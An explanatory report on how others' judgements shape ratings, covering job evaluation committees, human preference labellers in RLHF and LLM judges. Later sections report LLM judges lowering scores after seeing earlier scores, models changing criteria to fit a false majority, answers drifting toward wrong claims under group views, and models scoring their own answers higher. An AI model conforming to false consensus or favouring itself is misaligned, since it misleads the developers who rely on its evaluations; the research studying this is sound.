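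Even if averaging gave equally accurate scores, an organisation might want its committee to meet, because employees may be more willing to accept the resulting grades if their representatives helped to decide them. Many employers therefore use joint committees of managers and employee or union representatives.

The guide published by East Dunbartonshire Council recommends a committee of six to eight members plus a chair, with decisions made by consensus instead of majority vote. It doesn't require equal numbers from each side, because it describes the committee as a problem-solving team and not a negotiating body. According to the guide, joint involvement should commit both sides to the result, and an employment tribunal would be more likely to consider a jointly agreed scheme fair if someone brought an equal pay claim.

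UNISON's *Job evaluation schemes* (2023) acknowledges that scoring always involves some subjectivity. The union wants its representatives on trained panels to help prevent whim, favouritism and prejudice from influencing pay. It also sees negotiations over job evaluation as a chance to recruit and organise members. A representative may therefore want both to judge each job fairly and to get a good result for the union's members, and a manager may have a similar conflict over costs.

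Members still have these interests when their committee is called a problem-solving team. Morgeson and Campion suggest that when management and unions are in serious conflict, members may reach ratings through threats and negotiation, and may even receive instructions on how to respond. Members who follow the same instructions contribute only one opinion between them.

There is little direct evidence of how often members of job evaluation committees influence one another's scores. *The Politics of Pay* (Benson and Hornsby, 1988) surveyed 44 evaluators from eight teams about the tactics people use to influence these committees. Their reported use of these tactics was related to personal characteristics, but Morgeson and Campion consider the sample too small and some of the measures too unreliable to establish these relationships clearly. One tactic they discuss is pointing out that everyone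 can leave sooner if the group agrees. This requires no conflict between unions and managers, and it would probably work best late in a long session.

It is also uncertain how much taking part increases acceptance. Morgeson, Campion and Maertz (2001) point out in *Understanding Pay Satisfaction* that organisations involve employees in job evaluation partly to make them more satisfied with their pay, but that researchers have rarely tested whether this works.

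Seeking scores that both sides accept can make the scores less accurate. According to UNISON, a scheme has to be analytical, thorough, impartial, reliable and gender neutral to defend an employer against an equal pay claim. A committee that trades a level on one job for a level on another might satisfy all its members without being impartial. The people most at risk are those whose jobs nobody on the committee knows well. A committee of eight can't include someone from every occupation, so kitchen porters, for example, may have no one there to point out how much lifting they do.

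## Human preference labels for training models

People who label data for AI developers can affect a model's answers to anyone who uses it. They mostly work alone and may never have to agree on a score, but they are still exposed to other people's judgements through training sessions, chat channels and rules about pay.

A *preference label* records which of two or more model outputs a rater judged better. Developers collect these labels because people can often recognise a helpful or tactful answer even when they can't write down what makes it so.

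### From a label to a trained model

The best-known way to use preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of the model's outputs, and the developer uses their labels to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how the language model behaved before this step.

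Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. If A and B are two answers to the same prompt, with reward scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

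Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, either way, developers usually assume each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. A label that one rater copied from another breaks this assumption, but it looks the same in the data as an independent label.

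### How other people's judgements reach a rater

A labelling pipeline might include the following steps, though not every developer uses them all.

| Step | How someone else's judgement can affect the labels |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | The developer hires people whose test answers match those of its researchers |
| Calibration | Raters discuss practice items until they apply the guidelines in the same way |
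| Labelling | Raters ask about hard cases in a shared chat, or start from a label that software has filled in |
| Adjudication | A reviewer reads the earlier labels before settling a disagreement |
| Pay and monitoring | Raters earn more, or keep their jobs, by agreeing with others |

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They compared applicants' rankings with their own and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

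Hiring only raters who often agree with the researchers on a screening test can make raters agree more with one another, even if they never communicate. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 80% of pairs, while the other 40 have a different taste and agree on 65%. If passing requires agreement on at least 15 of 20 pairs, about 80% of the first group and 25% of the second would pass. People who share the researchers' taste would then make up 83% of those hired, compared with 60% of applicants.

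A shared chat can also influence raters while they work. If a rater asks whether a polite refusal is better than a partial answer, and a researcher says it is, everyone who reads the reply may label later refusals the same way. This is useful if the instructions were unclear, but the labels no longer show what the raters would have preferred on their own.

In its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement. But it also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks made the raters' judgements less independent, perhaps unavoidably.

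Recent reporting suggests that chat and review are still part of this work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports on an investigation by the news outlet 404 Media, which found that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. The contractors have Slack channels, and some audit other people's work. The reporting doesn't establish how often contractors change a preference because of a colleague.

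The investigation was mainly about contractors who let AI tools do their work, against the rules. This could also make raters agree. If a hundred raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better, their labels will share its mistakes, even if none of them sees another's label.

Published research often leaves out how teams handled disagreement. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long generated text. More than half did not report whether the human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how disagreements were resolved. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether a third person voted independently or the first two reviewers talked until one gave way.

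### Why unanimous labels can mislead

Suppose five raters label each pair of outputs, and each rater prefers output A to output B with probability 0.6. If the raters choose independently, all five choose A with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, and all five choose B with probability 0.4⁵, or 1.0%, so about 8.8% of pairs get unanimous labels.

Now suppose that each of the last four raters copies the first half the time and decides alone otherwise. If the first rater chose A, each later rater chooses A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the first chose B, each later rater chooses B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The share of unanimous pairs is then

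0.6 × 0.8⁴ + 0.4 × 0.7⁴ = 34.2%.

Unanimity is almost four times as common, but the raters have no more information about the outputs than before.

| | Independent raters | Later raters copy the first half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Vote is 5–0 | 8.8% | 34.2% |
| Vote is 4–1 | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| Vote is 3–2 | 57.6% | 24.4% |
| Majority prefers A | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Unanimous pairs that favour A | 88.4% | 71.9% |

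Copying does not change the average label in this example, because 60% of all labels still favour A. A developer who trained on every label separately would get the right average, but less precisely than from independent labels. The five labels would be about as informative as 2.1 independent ones, and adding more raters who copied in this way would never raise that figure above four.

Copying does more damage if the developer uses agreement to decide which pairs to trust. Suppose half the pairs are close, like the one above, and half are clear, with 95% of raters preferring the same output. The developer keeps only unanimous pairs to filter out the close ones. If the raters are independent, 77% of clear pairs and 9% of close ones pass, so about one in ten of the pairs kept is close. With copying, 86% of clear pairs and 34% of close ones pass, so more than one in four of the pairs kept is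 close.

Weighting by agreement has the same problem. If a developer weights each pair by its vote margin, a 5–0 vote counts five times as much as a 3–2 vote. When raters can see each other's votes, the average weight of a close pair rises from about 2.0 to 3.2, so close pairs have more influence on the reward model's training even though they are no clearer.

Keeping only unanimous pairs can distort the reward model even when raters are independent. Raters favour A in 88% of the unanimous close pairs, so a reward model trained only on pairs like these would learn a reward gap of about 2.0, when the true gap is 0.41. If raters copy one another, the model would learn a gap of 0.94. This is closer to the true gap only because the filter keeps more unanimous votes for the less popular output.

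The average label can also change if the same person always goes first. Suppose that in a group of five, the lead rater always chooses B and the other four would each choose A 60% of the time. If they all rated independently, A would get 48% of the labels, but if the other four copied the lead rater half the time, A would get only 24%. A reward model trained on all the labels would then learn preferences close to the lead rater's.

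Adding raters helps less when they copy one another. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, AI researchers commonly collect three to five ratings for each test item and take the majority. The study, by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, found that reliable comparisons between models generally need more than ten raters per item. If nine of ten raters each copied the first rater half the time, the ten would be only about as informative as 2.7 independent raters.

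Raters can also make the same errors because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress could change which answers raters prefer. Suppose rested raters choose A 60% of the time, strained raters choose it 80% of the time, and each group provides half the labels. The reward model will learn a 70% preference for A, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will only narrow the estimate around 70%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested this hypothesis on real labels.

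### How much bad labels matter

The usual checks may miss a serious problem with preference labels. Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) trained reward models of two sizes after swapping a random share of the labels in a public preference dataset. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. But with 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

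Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences reversed, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. Raters have the most reason to follow a colleague when they are unsure, so social influence may well be concentrated on close pairs.

A copied label is usually less harmful than a swapped one. In the five-rater example, copying leaves the average label unchanged, but swapping every label on a close pair reverses it. Wu's result applies better when a group follows one person whose taste differs from everyone else's.

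Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. When half the training labels were randomly swapped, the chosen answers were no better than randomly selected ones, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted reward model still gave its choices higher scores as the number of candidates increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

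### Experiments on instructions and interfaces

People's preferences also depend on how a developer asks for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had participants compare short routes taken by a vehicle in a delivery game. Each move subtracted one point, collecting a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. Participants learned these rules before comparing any routes.

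People can judge a route in at least two sensible ways. One is by partial return, the sum of the points earned along the route. The other is by regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best available one. A route that picks up a nearby coin but turns away from the destination may look good by partial return and bad by regret.

In the first experiment, 39 participants saw each route's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Seeing either measure shifted participants' preferences significantly toward judging routes by that measure, although nobody had told them to use it.

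The second experiment trained people to judge routes by either partial return or regret, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training had a significant effect, but the researchers also reworded the question to match the training, which may explain part of the effect. When they trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the training in partial return carried over. Participants found regret harder to work out and reported more trouble concentrating, but they also leaned toward it without training, which left less room for training to change their judgments.

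Wording alone had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path people preferred, moved answers slightly but significantly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in the original game, but each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. A reward model relies on an assumption about how people form preferences, and it learns better when people behave as assumed. The researchers also argue that their methods change how people express what they value without changing the values themselves. That is plausible in a game where everyone knows how points are scored. If raters learn in a calibration session that a good answer always includes a warning, it is much harder to tell whether they have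 learned to express their own preferences or have adopted someone else's.

Software can also influence raters by filling in a label for them to accept or correct. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to classify tweets about government measures against the pandemic. One group of seven worked without suggestions, another saw suggestions from a model trained on experts' labels, and a third saw suggestions from a model that also adapted to each student's answers. They removed one student from the third group who had averaged less than a second per tweet and accepted almost every suggestion.

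| Group | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) | Accuracy on control tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.48 | 71% |
| Fixed model | 0.78 | 91% |
| Adapting model | 0.65 | 83% |

The suggestions seem to have made students more consistent and more accurate, but results on the control tweets overstate the benefit. Those tweets came from the 200 expert-labelled tweets that the researchers used to build the model, and the fixed model's suggestions for them were 97% correct. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was only 68% accurate. Worse suggestions could still have increased agreement while reducing accuracy.

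Beck and colleagues conclude that students remained critical, because those who saw the fixed model's suggestions accepted only 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second. But students who rejected some suggestions could still have been influenced by others. A stronger test would randomly assign students to see either a correct or an incorrect suggestion for the same tweet.

Hindustan Times describes another controlled study, in which suggestions from a model made crowdworkers more confident but not faster, and pulled their labels toward the model's. The model then scored better when researchers tested it against those labels. This is a particular risk for preference data, because a developer may treat human agreement with a model as evidence that the model is right.

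Wu tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty participants each compared pairs of AI answers and explained their decisions. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these cases. One participant chose an answer linking Lucifer to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the substituted answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

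Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side on the explanation page, which made swaps harder to spot. Some of their explanations also matched their original choice, so participants who didn't object to a swap had not always changed their minds. The result is still a reason for caution about adjudication, because a reviewer who asks a rater to justify an earlier label may get a fluent defence of it even if the rater had no strong preference.

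None of these experiments showed preference labellers another labeller's choice. A direct test would show a colleague's label to only a random subset of raters, and there may be no published experiment that does this. The size of the effect in preference labelling is therefore uncertain, though related experiments make some effect likely.

### Paying and monitoring raters

Developers can't see how carefully a rater reads two long answers, so they usually have experts check some of the labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that expert checks work poorly for preferences because raters can legitimately disagree. In their model, a rater either compares the two answers carefully or chooses at random, and the developer has to estimate how often the rater is careful.

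Suppose an expert and a careful rater both come from a population in which 60% prefer output A to output B. They will choose the same output 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a rater who tosses a coin will match the expert 50% of the time. It would take roughly 5,000 such pairs to reliably tell the careful rater from the coin-tosser. On pairs where 95% of people agree, the careful rater would match the expert about 90% of the time, so expert checks work much better there.

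Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking how consistent raters are with themselves. In a simple version, a rater sees the same pair twice, some time apart. A rater with settled but unusual tastes will pass, while one who chooses at random will make the same choice only half the time. Raters gain nothing by guessing what their colleagues chose. However, a lazy rater could pass by always choosing the longer answer, and a careful one who finds two answers equally good could fail.

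They also compared two ways of paying raters based on such checks: a fixed bonus for reaching a target, and pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. For each, they calculated how much worse the developer does than under an ideal contract that could measure quality perfectly. Checking four times as many labels cuts this shortfall to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with the fixed bonus. No other kind of contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay.

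These results are mathematical, and they depend on the developer monitoring the right thing. If the developer measures quality by how often raters agree with their colleagues, a more effective payment scheme will encourage more imitation. Raters would then have much the same reason to guess one another's answers as judges who face retraining for disagreeing.

### Raters who want to steer the model

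A rater may also choose labels to influence the model. Someone who worries about overconfident medical advice could choose the more cautious answer every time, even when instructed to choose the more helpful one. The reward model could then learn to treat caution as part of helpfulness, even on prompts that nobody has labelled. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they favoured.

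Raters who report how strongly they prefer an output can also exaggerate, as panel members can when their scores are averaged. Taking the median would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but developers often train on the labels without doing so. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to repeated labels for one pair gives each output's share of the votes, which is a mean. Raters who only choose between A and B can't exaggerate on a single pair, though they can still choose against their own judgement.

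Liu, Wang and colleagues summarise a method by Hao and Duan (2024) for training models when raters misreport their preferences to pull the combined result toward what they want. The developer doesn't know at first which rater is most accurate, but learns this over many rounds while trying to lose as little as possible. A rater who exaggerates therefore risks being found inaccurate and losing influence later.

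It is difficult to decide what counts as an accurate rating. Later tests can show which raters were right about whether a computer program runs, but when raters judge whether a joke is offensive, the developer may have only other people's opinions to compare their ratings with. A rater with an honest minority view could then look the same as one trying to manipulate the model.

Other methods correct for a certain proportion of wrong labels or reduce the influence of labels that fit badly. Wu points out that these methods assume developers can identify the pattern of errors. The methods may work well when tired raters choose at random, but less well when a group consistently favours one kind of answer.

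Some raters misreport without having a cause to promote. A contractor who had trained models for several companies told 404 Media that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst output. If 10% of raters always chose the worse output on clear pairs, the share of labels for the better one would fall from 95% to 86%, and the gap the reward model learns would fall from 2.9 to 1.8. A self-consistency check would miss these raters, because someone who always picks the worse answer is consistent. Expert checks on clear pairs should catch them quickly.

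### When agreement is useful

Whether developers should want raters to agree depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's judgement to more cases than the developer has time to consider. Under *evidence*, they provide information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they help to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the people it will affect. Coyne's examples suggest what a disagreement would mean in each case:

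| Role | Example question | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Someone has misunderstood what the developer wants |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | At least one rater is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | The community may be divided |
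| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | People with a right to a say want different things |

Under extension, raters are meant to agree with the developer, so InstructGPT's selection test and chat room make sense. Raters should still follow the developer rather than each other, because if one rater misunderstands the instructions and five others copy the mistake, all six will agree on something the developer never wanted.

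Coyne considers agreement a reasonable check when raters provide evidence about facts, since people who are right about a drug dose should give the same answer. But agreement is a much weaker check if the raters have seen each other's labels. They would do better to share evidence, such as a page from a prescribing guide, than to share their conclusions.

Agreement among raters loses information when the developer wants to know how views differ. If 60% of a community finds an answer acceptable and 40% finds it offensive, five "acceptable" labels describe the community badly, even though the majority does hold that view. Coyne recommends recording the share of raters on each side in such cases. He also advises against testing raters for agreement with one another or with the developer, because this could remove people whose views the developer needs.

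The effect of discussion on the raters' authority is less clear. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature, and legislators normally argue before they vote. Discussion that changes raters' minds could make the decision more legitimate, especially if they hear from people the answer would harm. But their authority comes from representing the public, and they no longer do that well if the developer has selected them for agreement or if most of them follow the first speaker.

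A single pipeline often mixes these roles. The InstructGPT instructions asked raters to ensure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying whose idea of harm to use. One rater might apply company policy, a second their own conscience and a third what they think most people believe. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why raters often agree little. Calibration would make raters agree more, but if the developer then presented the labels as the public's view of harm, it would be misdescribing its own policy.

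Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, so that raters might follow the developer's wishes on tone and report their own views on offensiveness. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts when the developer combines them into one reward. Coyne accepts this, and points out that an ordinary preference label already combines them without anyone stating how much each one counts. For example, a rater who picks a blunt, accurate answer over a kind, vague one has decided alone how much accuracy and kindness count.

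Some disagreement arises because a rater has no settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of which raters to keep can therefore decide what the model learns about harm. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, since a thoughtful person may waver over a hard case.

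Raters without a settled opinion have the least reason to resist a colleague's. If they label alone, their answers will tend to vary when they see the same pair again, so the developer can notice their uncertainty. If they can see an earlier label and follow it each time, that uncertainty will look like a stable preference that several people share.

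## Language models as raters who see earlier scores

Developers often have a language model rate answers, because it can score thousands faster and more cheaply than people can. They use the scores to compare models, filter outputs and produce preference labels for training. Researchers call a model in this role an *LLM judge*.

An LLM judge can see earlier scores in several ways. A program that revises an answer until it scores well enough may include the last score in the judge's next prompt. Judges on a panel may read one another's scores before giving their own. Some developers show a judge a score on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests showing the judge a scored answer to a different question of the same type, so that it uses the scale more consistently. The scored answer works like a benchmark job, and a mistake in its score could likewise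 affect the scores the judge gives.

### Random earlier scores

Unlike experiments on people, experiments on language models can show how a rater would have scored an item without seeing an earlier score. A researcher can send a model the same item twice, once with the earlier score and once without it, and neither call has access to the other.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, did this with eight models. They had a ninth model write 20 competent but unexceptional texts, divided equally between summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

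| Condition | What the judge saw besides the task, the text and the scoring guide |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Revision | A note that the text was a revision |
| Earlier score | The same note, an attempt number, and an earlier score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99 |

The texts never changed, so a judge that scored independently should have given the same average in all three conditions. The difference between the first and second conditions shows the effect of calling the text a revision. The third condition adds the earlier score but also an attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues caution against attributing the difference between the second and third to the score alone.

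For example, GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when a note said it was a revision, and 4.36 when the model also saw the attempt number and an earlier score. The note lowered the average by 0.20, and the attempt number and earlier score together lowered it by another 0.44. The researchers picked this text because the effect was strong, so it isn't typical.

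The next table compares the earlier-score condition with the baseline across all 20 texts. Cohen's d is the change divided by the typical spread of the model's scores.

| Judge | Change in average score (95% interval) | Cohen's d | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −0.67 | −14.4 |
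| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though the change was tiny for two of them. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. By contrast, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) studied another bias and found that more accurate judges were less likely to change their verdict when the two answers swapped places.

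The average drop was only 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. Judges' ability to check the work themselves may not explain the difference, since answers to factual questions can also be checked and had the largest drop.

All the earlier scores were below 4, because a text that had already passed would not come back for revision, so the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that feedback from readers or a previous judge raised scores in every configuration it tested. Its judges were typed decision models, which are tuned to return a verdict in a fixed format without an explanation.

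### Whether the number acts as an anchor

If the earlier score is an anchor, a lower one should pull the new score down further. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 earlier scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9 for a single summary. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points, which gives an anchoring index of 0.27. A shift of 27% from the baseline score of 4.25 toward the average earlier score of about 2.5 would lower GPT-4.1's score by 0.47. The score fell by 0.43, so anchoring of the kind found in people could account for nearly all of the drop.

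The result changed when the researchers told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. GPT-4.1 then gave about the same score whether the earlier one was 1 or 3.9, but that score was still 0.46 points lower than when it got the same instruction without an earlier score. An anchor would not have this effect. Perhaps any sign that the text had failed before was enough to lower the score.

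Asking GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion in writing before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. The written assessment raised the scores GPT-4.1 gave when no earlier score was visible, while scores given after seeing an earlier one averaged 3.8 with or without the assessment.

The warning worked better on data from a company that checks whether messaging campaigns follow its rules. GPT-4.1 reclassified 222 samples that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of them at baseline, 23% with a revision note alone, and 11% with both the note and the old label.

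On another 219 samples, which the older classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. One model's results on one summary and one company's data can't establish when a warning will help.

### Judges that see other opinions

A judge may also see what others think about a question without seeing any scores. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had models answer factual questions, then answer them again after reading the supposed views of six people. The six were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. Judges rated the truthfulness of each final answer from 1 to 5, once without the six views and once with them.

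The judge had to rate the same answer twice because the views changed the answers too. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a measure of how far answers supported the wrong claim rose from 14% to 33% when all six people were wrong. A drop in ratings could therefore have come from worse answers rather than a change in the judge.

Guerra and colleagues estimated each judge's sensitivity to the six people's views. Sensitivity is positive if seeing the views raised the judge's ratings when the people were right and lowered its ratings when they were wrong, and negative if it did the opposite. On the same questions, sensitivity in log-odds was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, −0.33 for Gemma-2-9B, −0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B. When all six people were right, seeing their views multiplied Mistral's odds of rating an answer above any given level by about 1.9, and Gemma's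 by about 0.7.

The four sensitivities average only about 0.02. A developer who looked at just the average could conclude that the views had no effect, even though three of the four judges reacted to them.

A positive sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that the judge agreed with the six people. If all six are wrong, a judge that relies on them would mark down a correct answer but mark up an answer that repeats their mistake, and the sensitivity combines both reactions. The judges were also fairly unreliable without seeing the views. They agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235) and gave a 4 or 5 to only 73% of answers known to be correct.

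### Panels that share scores

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' scores get closer to human scores when the models discuss an item. Six models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles on a scale from 1 to 5. In the main arrangement, one copy of a model was told to be strict and another to be lenient. Each copy scored the item alone, then read the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own, up to four times. The result was the mean of their final scores.

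The table gives the root-mean-square error, which is the typical distance from the human score, with large misses counting extra.

| Arrangement | Error on essays | Error on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges, sharing scores and reasons | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges, sharing scores and reasons | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| Strict and lenient judges, sharing reasons only | 1.040 | 0.994 |
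| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.884 |

Song and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to the strict and lenient roles. Discussion between two neutral judges increased the error by only 0.09 on essays and almost nothing on summaries, while discussion in the panels with roles increased it by 0.29 on essays and 0.13 on summaries.

The roles explain less of the loss when the aim is to rank the essays. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.504 for one judge and 0.499 for one strict judge, so strictness alone barely affected it. The correlation fell to 0.451 for two neutral judges and 0.424 for the strict and lenient pair, so about two thirds of the loss appeared even without the roles.

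The strict judge also had more influence than the lenient one. When each scored essays alone, the strict judge was 0.75 points below the human average and the lenient judge was 0.09 above it. Averaging their scores would have given a result 0.33 below the human average, but after they discussed the essays, the result was 0.59 below it.

The wording of the prompts may partly explain why discussion lowered scores more than averaging would have. When revising essay scores, the lenient judge was required to lower any high score it had given without evidence, while the strict judge was allowed, but not required, to raise scores that were too harsh. The instructions for summaries were more balanced, and discussion lowered the final summary scores by only 0.12 points more than averaging would have, compared with 0.26 for essays.

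Sharing scores brought the judges closer together. When Song and colleagues hid the scores, the final gap between the strict and lenient judges widened from 0.18 to 0.39 on essays and from 0.08 to 0.22 on summaries. Hiding the scores also increased the average error, so visible scores seem to have helped these panels. The panels were already scoring too low, and they scored even lower when the judges could read only each other's reasons.

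Song and colleagues did not hide the scores from two neutral judges, so that benefit might not extend to judges without opposing roles. Their method also removed every number from the written reasons, including numbers that were not scores. For two of the six models, hiding the scores slightly reduced the error on essays.

Judges that agreed more were not necessarily more accurate. With Qwen3.5-9B in both roles, the gap between the two judges' essay scores shrank from 1.00 to 0.09 after one exchange, but the panel's final error was 1.08, versus 0.64 when the model judged alone. With Gemma3-4B, the two judges ended 0.56 points apart, and the panel was as accurate as a single judge.

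Models can also agree without influencing one another. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models score one another's answers without seeing other judges' scores. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.61. Kohli describes the shared errors of his nine judges as herding, though they never saw one another's answers. For six of the nine, removing just that judge made the majority vote more accurate.

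### Debates and meta-judges

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, studied debates in which one model decides which of two answers is better and a second model criticises its verdict. They checked how often the final verdict stayed the same when they made a change that should not matter, such as adding a statement that most people preferred one answer.

Debate made verdicts less stable. Before any debate, with DeepSeek-V3 as both judge and critic, the majority statement left 74.8% of verdicts on one dataset unchanged. That share fell to 72.1% after one round and 71.9% after three. Ma and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in stability after the first round across the biases they tested, and further rounds did not reverse it.

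They interpret this as debate amplifying bias, but noise could also explain part of it. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, so two debates might reach different verdicts even if the question stayed the same. The measure also counts every changed verdict, including any that moved away from the supposed majority.

A *meta-judge* reads the separate verdicts of several judges, then picks one or writes its own. The stability of its verdicts was typically within about 2% of a single judge's, even though it saw the other judges' scores. The instability in debates may therefore come more from arguing against a critic than from seeing another judge's verdict.

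### What carries over from human raters

These experiments show that visible opinions can change a model's scores, but they provide much less evidence about why. Some of the results are consistent with learning. The prompts in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues presented the random scores as genuine, so a judge that gave them some weight was responding reasonably to false information, much like the grant reviewers who saw invented scores. It is hard to say how much weight was reasonable, because each score supposedly belonged to an earlier version of the text.

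Status may matter too. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, when all six people were wrong, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the measured support for the wrong claim from 26% to 40%. This effect was on the models answering the questions, not on the judges.

Pressure to agree is a poor explanation for why a model moves toward earlier scores within a single call, because the model has no pay, reputation or working relationship to protect. The usual test for pressure is to ask for the score again in private. This doesn't work on models, because a model will tend to go back to its usual score in any new call that leaves out the other scores, whatever caused it to move.

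A model's written reasoning can read as if the model gave in to social pressure. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models such as DeepSeek-R1 that first evaluated answers independently, then changed their criteria to fit a false majority opinion. The reasoning may show how the verdict changed, but it isn't evidence that the model feared disagreeing.

To bargain, a rater must also prefer one result to another. In the study by Margalit and colleagues, most models scored their own answers higher than other models did, which resembles the way sports judges favour compatriots. But a model might give high scores to its own writing style without trying to win.

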